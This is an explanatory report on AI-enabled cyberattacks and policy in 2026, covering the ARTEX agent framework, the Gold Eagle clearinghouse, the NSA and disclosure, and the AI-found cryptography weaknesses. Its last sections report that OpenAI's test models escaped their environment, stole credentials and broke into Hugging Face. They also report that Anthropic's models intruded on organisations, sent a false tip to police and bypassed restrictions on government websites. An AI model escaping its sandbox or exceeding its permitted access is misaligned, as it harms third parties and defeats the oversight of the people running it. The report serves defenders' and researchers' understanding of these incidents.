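Governments also warn companies about attackers who use AI. Three public warnings in late 2026 dealt with programs such as ARTEX, which runs a team of AI agents to test a network's defences. Its author released it free in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October after attackers adopted it, but copies still circulate. The FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told defenders different things:

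| | FBI, 13 November | NCSC, 24 November | FBI, 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | ARTEX and attacks that used it | Attacks with ARTEX and similar programs | Automated attacks on government, police and other sectors since October |
| What to look for | Indicators, bursts of automated requests, unexpected changes to permissions | Signs of AI agents in the organisation's own logs | 102 internet addresses |
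| What to do | List every system open to the internet, limit requests, restrict access | An eight-point plan | Protect exposed portals and cloud systems, respond faster |

NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* notes that the FBI marked its first warning CLEAR under the Traffic Light Protocol, so anyone could share it. But attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The warning came after three months of this activity, so it could only help later victims.

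The NCSC focused more on weaknesses than on particular attackers. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays its warning that AI tools can take minutes to find weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years. These are mostly weak or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, so a business could install every patch and still be open to attack.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC recommends limiting how many requests an account can make and keeping useful details out of error messages, because an agent uses them to plan its next step. The NCSC also suggests planting "honeytokens", such as a false password where no legitimate user would go. Anyone who tries the password sets off an alarm, which gives the defender its own indicator of an attack, whatever address or model the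 attacker uses. Most of the guidance takes skilled staff and time to follow, though, and a small business may have neither.

The addresses in the FBI's December warning were much quicker to use. *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bureau published 102 of them, which a company can load into its firewall within minutes. They can cover only part of the problem, because attackers can move to new computers, and the security company Infrawatch has counted 8,105 computers running ARTEX or similar programs. Some of those must belong to honest testers.

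Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't say which agencies the attackers had targeted or who was responsible. The FBI may have been a victim itself. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report of intrusions into the Agriculture Department, an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database that police use to share warrants. Officials reportedly suspect hackers affiliated with China, which rejects the allegation. Government agencies, like companies, can have reasons to say little about their own breaches.

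Between the two warnings, on 30 November, the FBI began a 90-day campaign called Countershift. According to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, the campaign's advice includes deciding beforehand who may act in an emergency. Otherwise, a company could spend two hours of a three-hour intrusion looking for someone authorized to shut down a server.

A private notice can be more useful than any of these public warnings because it tells an organisation that it has a problem itself. The NCSC's Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that enrolment rose by 52%. An AI developer that finds a list of targets in its logs could pass the list to a service like this, which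 may already have a contact at each organisation.

The FBI also has information that developers could use. It examined ARTEX servers that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. ARTEX can also connect to Claude and GPT, so some attackers' servers may hold API keys for those models. If the FBI found such keys and passed them to Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies could revoke them and search their logs for other victims. The FBI asked the public for information about ARTEX, but the published accounts don't say whether it gave developers any information.

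Neither the FBI nor a developer can do this when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers. No developer has a log of those conversations, and the evidence is on the attacker's machines and the victim's network.

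## Gold Eagle: the US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found by AI

AI models that can attack a network can also find flaws in its software before an attacker does. In 2026 they began finding flaws faster than people could fix them, and the US government set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to sort the reports and get fixes to the people who need them.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in April Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can detect very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave it only to a group called Project Glasswing, whose members could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. The founding partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, and the group later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Within weeks the group had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of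 high or critical severity, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*.

Fixing the flaws takes much longer than finding them. If confirming, repairing and testing each flaw takes three working days, 10,000 flaws would keep about 130 engineers busy for a year. Microsoft and Google could spare that many, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that other companies build into their products. Few of those companies keep a list of the open-source code they use. When attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool, in 2021, CISA and the industry needed months to find and fix the affected products, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

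The security company Mandiant said in March that working attacks came an average of seven days before patches, and attackers can now use AI to write an attack within minutes of a flaw's discovery, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The company that finds a flaw may also have no connection with the people who can fix it or the thousands of businesses that run the software. Several companies may be scanning the same code with the same model, without knowing that another has already reported the flaw.

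### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. The clearinghouse must find and validate software vulnerabilities, coordinate scanning so that participants don't repeat one another's work, and organise repairs and the distribution of patches. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a vulnerability. The White House announced its launch on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline.

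Section 3 deals with the models that find the flaws. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can help choose. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE. A separate provision directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate.

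The order rules out using section 3 to create a licensing requirement. But ten days after signing it, the administration forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and its Mythos models offline over security concerns, and relented weeks later. Developers would probably remember that when deciding whether to volunteer a model for testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other ways the arrangement could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, the definition could be too narrow, or 30 days too short to find the risks.

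### One report's path through Gold Eagle

Imagine that a bank points an AI model at the code of an open-source mail server. The model finds a memory error that lets a stranger take over the machine. Two volunteers maintain the program, and 4,000 organisations run it. The bank's report should go through six steps:

| Step | What should happen | Status in the public accounts up to early September 2026 |
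|---|---|---|
| Intake | The bank reports the flaw online | Running, according to the White House |
| Validation | Somebody confirms that the flaw is real | CISA's older procedure is documented; officials say Gold Eagle has begun its own validation |
| Removal of duplicates | Software matches the report with others about the same flaw | CISA has released the tool but no results |
| Ranking | Engineers decide how urgent the repair is | Officials say it has begun; no published criteria |
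| Notice to the maker | An analyst contacts the two volunteers | Documented, through CISA's existing disclosure programme |
| Distribution of the fix | The 4,000 organisations get the patch | Promised; officials were still building the system in July |

The bank submits its report through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform that CERT/CC developed for its own disclosure work. Anyone can use it, and the law firm Steptoe notes that a sender can remain anonymous or leave contact details and join the discussion with the maker. VINCE existed before Gold Eagle, although some coverage of the launch called it "VINTS" and described it as new.

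The division of work between VINCE and Gold Eagle is less clear. Steptoe describes reports going from VINCE to Gold Eagle for triage. But according to Jamison's (2026) summary of CISA's August release, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle sorts reports first, and a case then opens in VINCE for any report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that CISA also tells people to "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure. The bank could reasonably wonder whether that includes a traditional flaw found by an AI model.

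CISA currently validates a report by asking the maker whether the researcher's claim is correct and, if necessary, having a laboratory assess the technical impact. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes this practice, along with a check of each report against existing CVEs and old cases. This works for a few reports at a time. If the volunteers received 300 reports and spent three hours on each, they would need 900 hours. If Gold Eagle first removed 200 duplicates and 60 mistakes, the remaining 40 reports would take them 120 hours.

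Removing duplicates is hard because two companies can describe the same flaw very differently. The bank might report that a stranger can take over the server, while a hospital reports only that an unusual email makes it crash. Wrongly merging two reports is more dangerous than missing a duplicate. If the software merges reports about two similar errors in neighbouring parts of the code, the volunteers may fix one error and miss the other.

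A White House official said at the launch that a team of engineers from industry and government would rank the flaws and fix them in a way that limits the risk to companies installing the patches. The government hasn't published the team's criteria. CISA's decision tree for federal agencies would be an obvious starting point, but its first question is whether attackers are already known to be using the flaw, and the answer will nearly always be no for a flaw the bank's model has just found.

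An analyst then puts the bank in touch with the two volunteers through VINCE. This is the best-documented step because CISA and CERT/CC have done it for years.

The last step, telling affected organisations about flaws, is the least developed. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that officials were still creating a way to do this without leaks. If each organisation given an early warning had a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 98% with all 4,000. Gold Eagle could warn only the hospitals and power companies in advance, but everyone else would then learn of the flaw at the same time as the attackers. Waiting for the patch doesn't avoid the problem either, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of open-source code to see what changed.

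### Flaws in AI models

Gold Eagle appears to collect reports of flaws in ordinary software rather than in AI systems, although the order calls it an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The order refers only to software vulnerabilities and patches, and CISA describes the reports as "AI-enabled", which concerns how someone found the flaw.

Nothing in the order or in the published accounts of CISA's guidance expressly excludes AI-specific vulnerabilities. Langflow's missing login check would easily qualify, and a prompt injection that steals data might too. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* uses the same definition of a security vulnerability as the 2015 Act, so a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text is again a doubtful case.

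Even if the clearinghouse accepted a report of a jailbreak, it would have little to offer the sender. Its tools remove duplicate reports and distribute patches, but developers can't fix a jailbreak with a patch that customers install. Researchers who find a jailbreak would still do better to write to each developer.

### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism is about who runs Gold Eagle. The White House put it in the Treasury Department, apparently in part because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that Treasury has neither the mission nor the relationships. Researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC, and they already work with CISA. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, which secures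 AI-written code, pointed out that Congress gave the job to CISA. He would restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead.

CISA replies that it helps run the clearinghouse. That answers part of the objection, because the two volunteers will probably deal with an analyst at CERT/CC or CISA, not with Treasury. But when there are too many reports, somebody has to decide whose come first, and a department responsible for banks could easily favour banking software over the systems that run a water plant. At the launch, the administration hadn't said which agency would oversee daily operations or how Gold Eagle would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

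Funding is a more immediate problem. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found that Treasury hadn't specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. Moussouris said that CERT/CC doesn't have the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Even a small shortage of analysts can cause such delays. If 100 reports arrive each working day and the analysts can handle 80, the backlog reaches 1,200 reports after 60 working days, and a new report waits three weeks for an analyst. After 240 working days, the wait is 12 weeks.

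On Luta Security's website, Moussouris compares a disclosure programme that can't process what it takes in to "an organism without a digestive system". Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which operates CERT/CC, plans to use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before the analysts see them. This should shorten the queue, as long as the software is reliable enough that analysts don't have to redo its work, but it can't write the volunteers' patch or make a vendor answer.

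Private groups have also set up their own hubs. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and the software security company Chainguard created Athena. Noah Ringler, who formerly led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned why the government needs a separate clearinghouse when it could give existing structures more resources. Stamos said the private sector is already doing the job well. The number of hubs is still growing. In August, California announced a state programme for finding vulnerabilities.

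CISA says Gold Eagle supplements private efforts rather than replacing them. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, hopes the hubs can work together, and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Without one, the bank might report the mail server flaw to Gold Eagle while a hospital reports it to Akrites. The volunteers could then receive two different deadlines, and publishing the flaw on the earlier date would expose the users whom the later date was meant to protect. The hubs could prevent this fairly easily by agreeing on one case number and one publication date for each flaw.

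Gold Eagle will see only a small share of all flaws, because most people report to the maker first. Moussouris also noted that it can coordinate scanning only among participants, while researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they like. Lorenc doesn't expect anyone to report there first, but thinks people will use it for flaws that need national coordination. The mail server flaw deserves a national effort, unlike a flaw in a program with 30 users. This modest role would suit Gold Eagle's budget.

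Companies may also stay away for legal reasons. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there is little detail about how the government would protect companies that report flaws, which matters most when no fix exists yet. The White House is relying on the 2015 Act, and an official said in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the Act expire.

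A store of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a spy or a criminal. Moussouris asked why anyone would attack more than a thousand software projects separately when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The Congressional Research Service warned that attackers might target the clearinghouse. Much of the information is already at risk because software makers keep lists of their own unpatched flaws, but without the clearinghouse a thief would have to break into many companies to collect it. Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by leaving working attack code with the flaw's finder and the software's maker, and by deleting technical details once a patch is out, but it is unclear whether it does either.

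### What critics think it could do well

Several of the same critics think a limited version would help. Moussouris said that a clearinghouse that checks findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would turn "AI noise into defensive signal". She also thought a realistic benefit would be to stop government agencies from repeating one another's scans. Lorenc thought the worry about false reports was a bit outdated, because organisations have become much better at telling real flaws from false ones when they use models like Mythos.

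Telling people about patches had more support. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can tell the volunteers which of 40 real flaws to fix first. It can also tell a power company how to protect a machine that nobody can patch, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet. Users sometimes write patches for old software versions that the maker no longer supports, and Gold Eagle could tell others about them. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expected small operators such as local governments to benefit most, since they can't afford to search for flaws themselves.

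Published accounts from August and early September do not give the number of reports received, the number of flaws fixed or the time taken. The White House announced that intake had begun in July, but that does not show whether patches reached anyone sooner. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Three figures would be a good start and would not reveal any unpatched flaw: the median time from a report to the first contact with the maker, the share of reports that are duplicates, and the share of warned operators that install a patch within a week.

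### The NSA and the decision to disclose or keep a flaw

The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and also spies on foreign ones, sometimes by exploiting flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. The mail server flaw endangers the 4,000 organisations that run it, but it is useful to the NSA if one of them is a foreign ministry. The agency therefore has reason to want the flaw reported to the government but the repair delayed.

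It has acted on both interests before. The NSA reportedly used a Windows flaw for more than five years before telling Microsoft about it in early 2017. Hackers then published the NSA's attack tool, and criminals built it into WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals that May. In January 2020, the agency instead reported a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and Microsoft patched it.

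The government makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw that isn't publicly known and wants to keep it secret must submit it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Representatives of about ten departments and agencies, including Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA, then compare the flaw's value for intelligence and policing with the harm it could cause. They consider how widely people use the product and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, and every year the representatives reconsider each flaw kept secret. The charter makes exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners. In its first public figures, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023 but didn't say how many it kept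 secret.

AI makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret. If *n* other groups are looking for it and each has a probability *p* of finding it within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If three groups each have a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 14%. With ten groups using strong AI models and a 30% chance each, it is 97%. The inputs are invented, and the formula assumes that the groups search independently. But the example shows why a board that could reasonably have kept a flaw secret in 2017 might have to disclose the same flaw now.

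The executive order doesn't mention the process or prohibit the NSA from using Gold Eagle's reports for spying. The government would have trouble suppressing the bank's report, because the bank could write to the volunteers itself. But if the volunteers need 60 days to write a patch, the NSA could use the flaw in the meantime without anyone having decided to keep it secret. The 2015 Act appears to rule this out for information it covers, because agencies may use what companies share only for listed purposes, most of them defensive. A written rule for Gold Eagle would be clearer and wouldn't expire with the Act.

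There is less protection against the government withholding flaws that the clearinghouse finds with its own scans. No outsider knows about those flaws, so nobody would notice if the government never reported one to the software's maker. The government could promise to report all of them to the makers, or at least publish how many it holds back.

Excluding the NSA would have a drawback, because the agency knows which flaws foreign attackers are using. But it could share what it knows about attackers without seeing the details of every unpatched flaw.

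### The December dispute over cryptography

The hardest case so far involves a weakness in the mathematics of cryptography rather than in a product. Cryptography uses mathematical methods to keep data private and prove who sent it, and it protects bank payments, medical records and software updates. If one of these methods is weak, thousands of products have the same problem and no single company can fix it. Replacing the method takes years because both ends of a connection have to change.

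AI models had already found weaknesses in cryptography that few people, if any, used. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found a way to attack HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. ITWeb reports that the attack made the smallest version about 67 million times easier to break, and that HAWK's developers withdrew it from NIST's selection process the next day. Anthropic noted in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that the finding didn't affect any system in use, so the company could publish the details safely.

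In November Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its findings on lattice cryptography, the basis of some of the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It published the findings on 30 November. Knodel (2026) describes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* how the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside experts, found no practical break of the standards in use. At the key sizes people use, the new method would need more computation than known attacks. Rumours had spread before publication, but because of the private review, experts could correct them on the day the findings were published.

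The companies have handled more serious findings very differently. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the affected methods or mention Gold Eagle. Its procedures would have helped little, since there is no maker to notify and no patch to distribute.

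Three days earlier, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA had publicly confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The NSA called for national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

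The NSA had also privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws*. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which draws partly on the Financial Times, describes a narrower request in which only small, tightly defined teams would continue the work, in close coordination with the NSA. The two versions are compatible if the agency wanted everyone outside those teams to stop. The NSA didn't immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about the request.

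Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause, and they defended testing as a way to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time to act. But they did some of what the NSA seems to have wanted by restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models, and withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

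The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports withholding details of a weakness while people assess it and prepare a defence, but opposes slowing legitimate research. She argues that people trust a cryptographic method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in continued confidence in cryptography.

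HAWK is good evidence for her position. If Anthropic had stopped testing cryptography in the spring, NIST might have approved the scheme, and companies might have spent years installing it before someone else found the weakness. The two companies' separate discoveries also suggest that other groups could make similar ones. However, both companies have unusually strong models and may be well ahead of most rivals.

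The NSA's request is still defensible, because each researcher who knows how to break a widely used method is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. Even a six-month pause could help if rivals need a year to catch up, because banks and hospitals could use the time to replace the weak methods. Like the decision to keep a flaw secret, the value of a pause depends on how likely others are to rediscover the flaw. It also depends on how quickly organisations can replace the methods. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, don't expect to finish doing so in their own systems until the first half of 2027, and a hospital with old equipment will probably take longer.

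The NSA's conflict of interest is especially awkward here. The agency intercepts encrypted messages, so a secret way to read them would be extremely useful to it. Under its request, the remaining researchers would have worked closely with the agency. But the NSA also publicly urges people to abandon vulnerable methods, which makes the weakness less useful for spying. That advice doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. An intelligence service could store a patient's encrypted records now and read them once it has a working attack.

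Outsiders also have to take the reassurances largely on trust. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of the UK's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and said there was no immediate danger. His statement is useful, but the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which has the same two interests as the NSA. Anthropic and OpenAI could show the findings in confidence to a few independent cryptographers, as Anthropic did with its lattice papers, and let them say publicly whether they agree that there is no immediate danger.

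Businesses have had to plan with very little detail. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used cryptographic method, according to the timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Customers might take this as a hint that P-256 is weak, but the government's joint statement named no method and set no deadlines for companies. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so a bank knows what to move to, but it still doesn't know which of its systems to move first.

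## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a public site for sharing models. Hugging Face's staff could see that an AI agent had attacked them, but not whose it was. OpenAI's staff noticed strange activity in their own systems several days later, and at first did not know that it had affected anyone else.

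The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a statement by OpenAI (2026), and the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date in July 2026 | Event | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | The models break into Hugging Face | Somebody was attacking it | Nothing about the break-in |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes a notice | An AI agent did it, owner unknown | Nothing about its own part |
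| 17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its data is affected | No change | Hugging Face had been attacked |
| 19 | A security alert goes off at OpenAI | No change | Its models were misbehaving in its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials | OpenAI's models were probably responsible | The same |
| 21 | OpenAI publishes its part in the breach | Public knowledge | Public knowledge |

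Other accounts give slightly different dates. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later Hugging Face timeline that starts on 9 July because it includes activity on other companies' systems before the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's inquiry as a customer to 16 July instead of 17 July.

### How the companies matched their evidence

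On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found credentials for Hugging Face among files that the models had stored in an account at an outside company, which OpenAI's technical report calls Organization 1. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found, in its own investigation, the same account at Organization 1 and the hostname of an OpenAI server (the name that other computers use to find it).

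The three matches varied in strength. Two unconnected attackers could have obtained the same credentials, so OpenAI took that match to mean only that the companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname was better evidence because it belonged to OpenAI. The account linked the two investigations because OpenAI's models had stored files there and Hugging Face had found it while tracing its attacker.

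All three are ordinary indicators, which are much easier to compare than the conversations that made up most of the evidence in Anthropic's espionage case. OpenAI also benefited from asking about the credentials before it understood what had happened. If it had finished its investigation first, it would have missed the reply that explained them.

### Delays in detection and in sharing

OpenAI took much longer to notice the problem than to tell Hugging Face about it. The same is true of a software flaw that its models used before the breach, and of a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July:

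| Case | From the event to the developer's discovery | From discovery to telling the affected party |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 8 days (11 to 19 July) | 1 day |
| Flaw in JFrog's software | 9 days (26 June to 5 July) | 1 day |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 72 days (18 July to 28 September) | 9 days |

The figures for OpenAI are generous because its staff had seen earlier signs of trouble:

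| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the internet when it wasn't allowed to | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the wider problem |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a security test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of an internal program | Took it offline, removed the agents' access and rebuilt it; security tests resumed on 7 July |

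The people who saw the first sign and the people who led the response in July worked for the same company. Evidently, information about an attack can fail to pass between teams as well as between firms. The decision of 27 June is easier to understand, because the test was supposed to make models hack things and an alert about hacking probably looked fairly normal. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test.

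Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner, though perhaps not as soon as it could have. The attacker moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests they didn't always do so before.

### What earlier warnings could have changed

OpenAI might have been able to warn Hugging Face in May, because models in unrelated work had used Hugging Face users' credentials that were exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July breach. But if it had recognised and reported the problem, Hugging Face could have searched for other exposed credentials and cancelled them.

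The next opportunity came after the break-in. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had extracted indicators from its records, but its notice didn't list any. OpenAI got in touch the next day. If Hugging Face had asked about the hostname then, OpenAI could have started its investigation two days earlier. OpenAI's models were still active in its research systems and gained administrator access to one group of servers on 19 July, which an earlier investigation might have prevented. It would have done little for Hugging Face, because the intrusion there was already over.

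It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had found the hostname by 17 July. The company had good reasons not to publish its indicators, since its analysis was unfinished and the attacker, if a criminal, could have read the list and changed servers. A hostname can also mislead, because attackers often work through other people's computers. Asking OpenAI privately would have avoided most of these risks.

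### Who else was told

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before publishing its notice. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, couldn't establish whether or when the FBI had received a report, and the bureau declined to comment. If Hugging Face included the hostname in its report, investigators could have linked the intrusion to OpenAI themselves.

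It was also unclear what the police should do once OpenAI came forward. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier, a security specialist, asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the main federal anti-hacking law. He compared the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that also got out of control. Prosecutors would probably struggle to prove intent, because OpenAI's staff hadn't told the models to attack Hugging Face and didn't know the models were doing it.

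On 16 July, before it knew how much damage the attacker had done, Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. It later found that the attacker had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test that OpenAI's models were taking, and had read some technical records of searches. Most users therefore replaced their tokens unnecessarily, but getting a warning three days after the intrusion ended was worth that small inconvenience.

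OpenAI had to warn other companies as well. By 28 July it had found that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners directly, so account holders might have to rely on the services to pass on the warning.

One application the models misused ran on the cloud platform Modal but belonged to a Modal customer. Early reports implied that the models had hacked Modal itself, and Forlini reports that Hugging Face then revised its account of the breach to make clear that they hadn't.

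OpenAI followed the usual steps of coordinated disclosure with JFrog, which makes a program that OpenAI ran in its research systems. The models had found several previously unknown flaws in the program. OpenAI reported the first one privately on 6 July and others later. It announced the breach on 21 July without naming the program, and named it on 28 July, after JFrog had released a fix. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), cloud customers already had the fix, and JFrog had told customers who run the program themselves to upgrade.

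JFrog praises OpenAI for reporting the flaws "responsibly and immediately". OpenAI is a JFrog customer, and the praise also draws attention to how fast JFrog worked. But the dates support it, at least for the first flaw, if the delay is measured from when OpenAI's staff discovered the problem rather than from 26 June, when the models began using that flaw.

### The wait for details

The public waited longer for a full explanation. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing OpenAI to release more. The next day, Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to publish details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wanted $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences. Hugging Face published a 23-page account on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven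 bullet points to its statement the next day.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first announcement. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published an independent review of the models' behaviour the same day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarised the findings, including the warning signs from late May.

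One argument for taking this time was that the companies' first accounts described materially different attack paths, as The Record noted. A full report based on either one alone could have sent defenders looking for the wrong thing. But the short version left out important facts. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was true of the activity in OpenAI's own systems, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had also found the break-in at Hugging Face by itself.

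### The models that refused to read the logs

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. It first gave the records to leading commercial models hosted on their developers' servers, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said had refused "a large part" of the work.

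Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Because the model ran on its own computers, the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

Refusals like these can delay information sharing, because a victim has to find the indicators before it can share them. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a large model. A hospital or a small software company might have neither, and would have to read the records by hand or pay someone else to do it.

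The safeguards exist for a good reason, though, and Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against them. A request to explain 500 attack commands looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or from someone learning to attack. Developers can address this by verifying users in advance. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for approved security teams, but only after Hugging Face had done most of the work. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

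### Anthropic's disclosures and the Philadelphia police

Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, and said it had notified the victim. OpenAI's announcement very probably prompted the search and so helped to uncover break-ins that Anthropic had missed for months.

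Anthropic then extended its search to tests that use live websites (ITmedia, *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*), and published the results on 9 October. *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary) describes models that used basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on public data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

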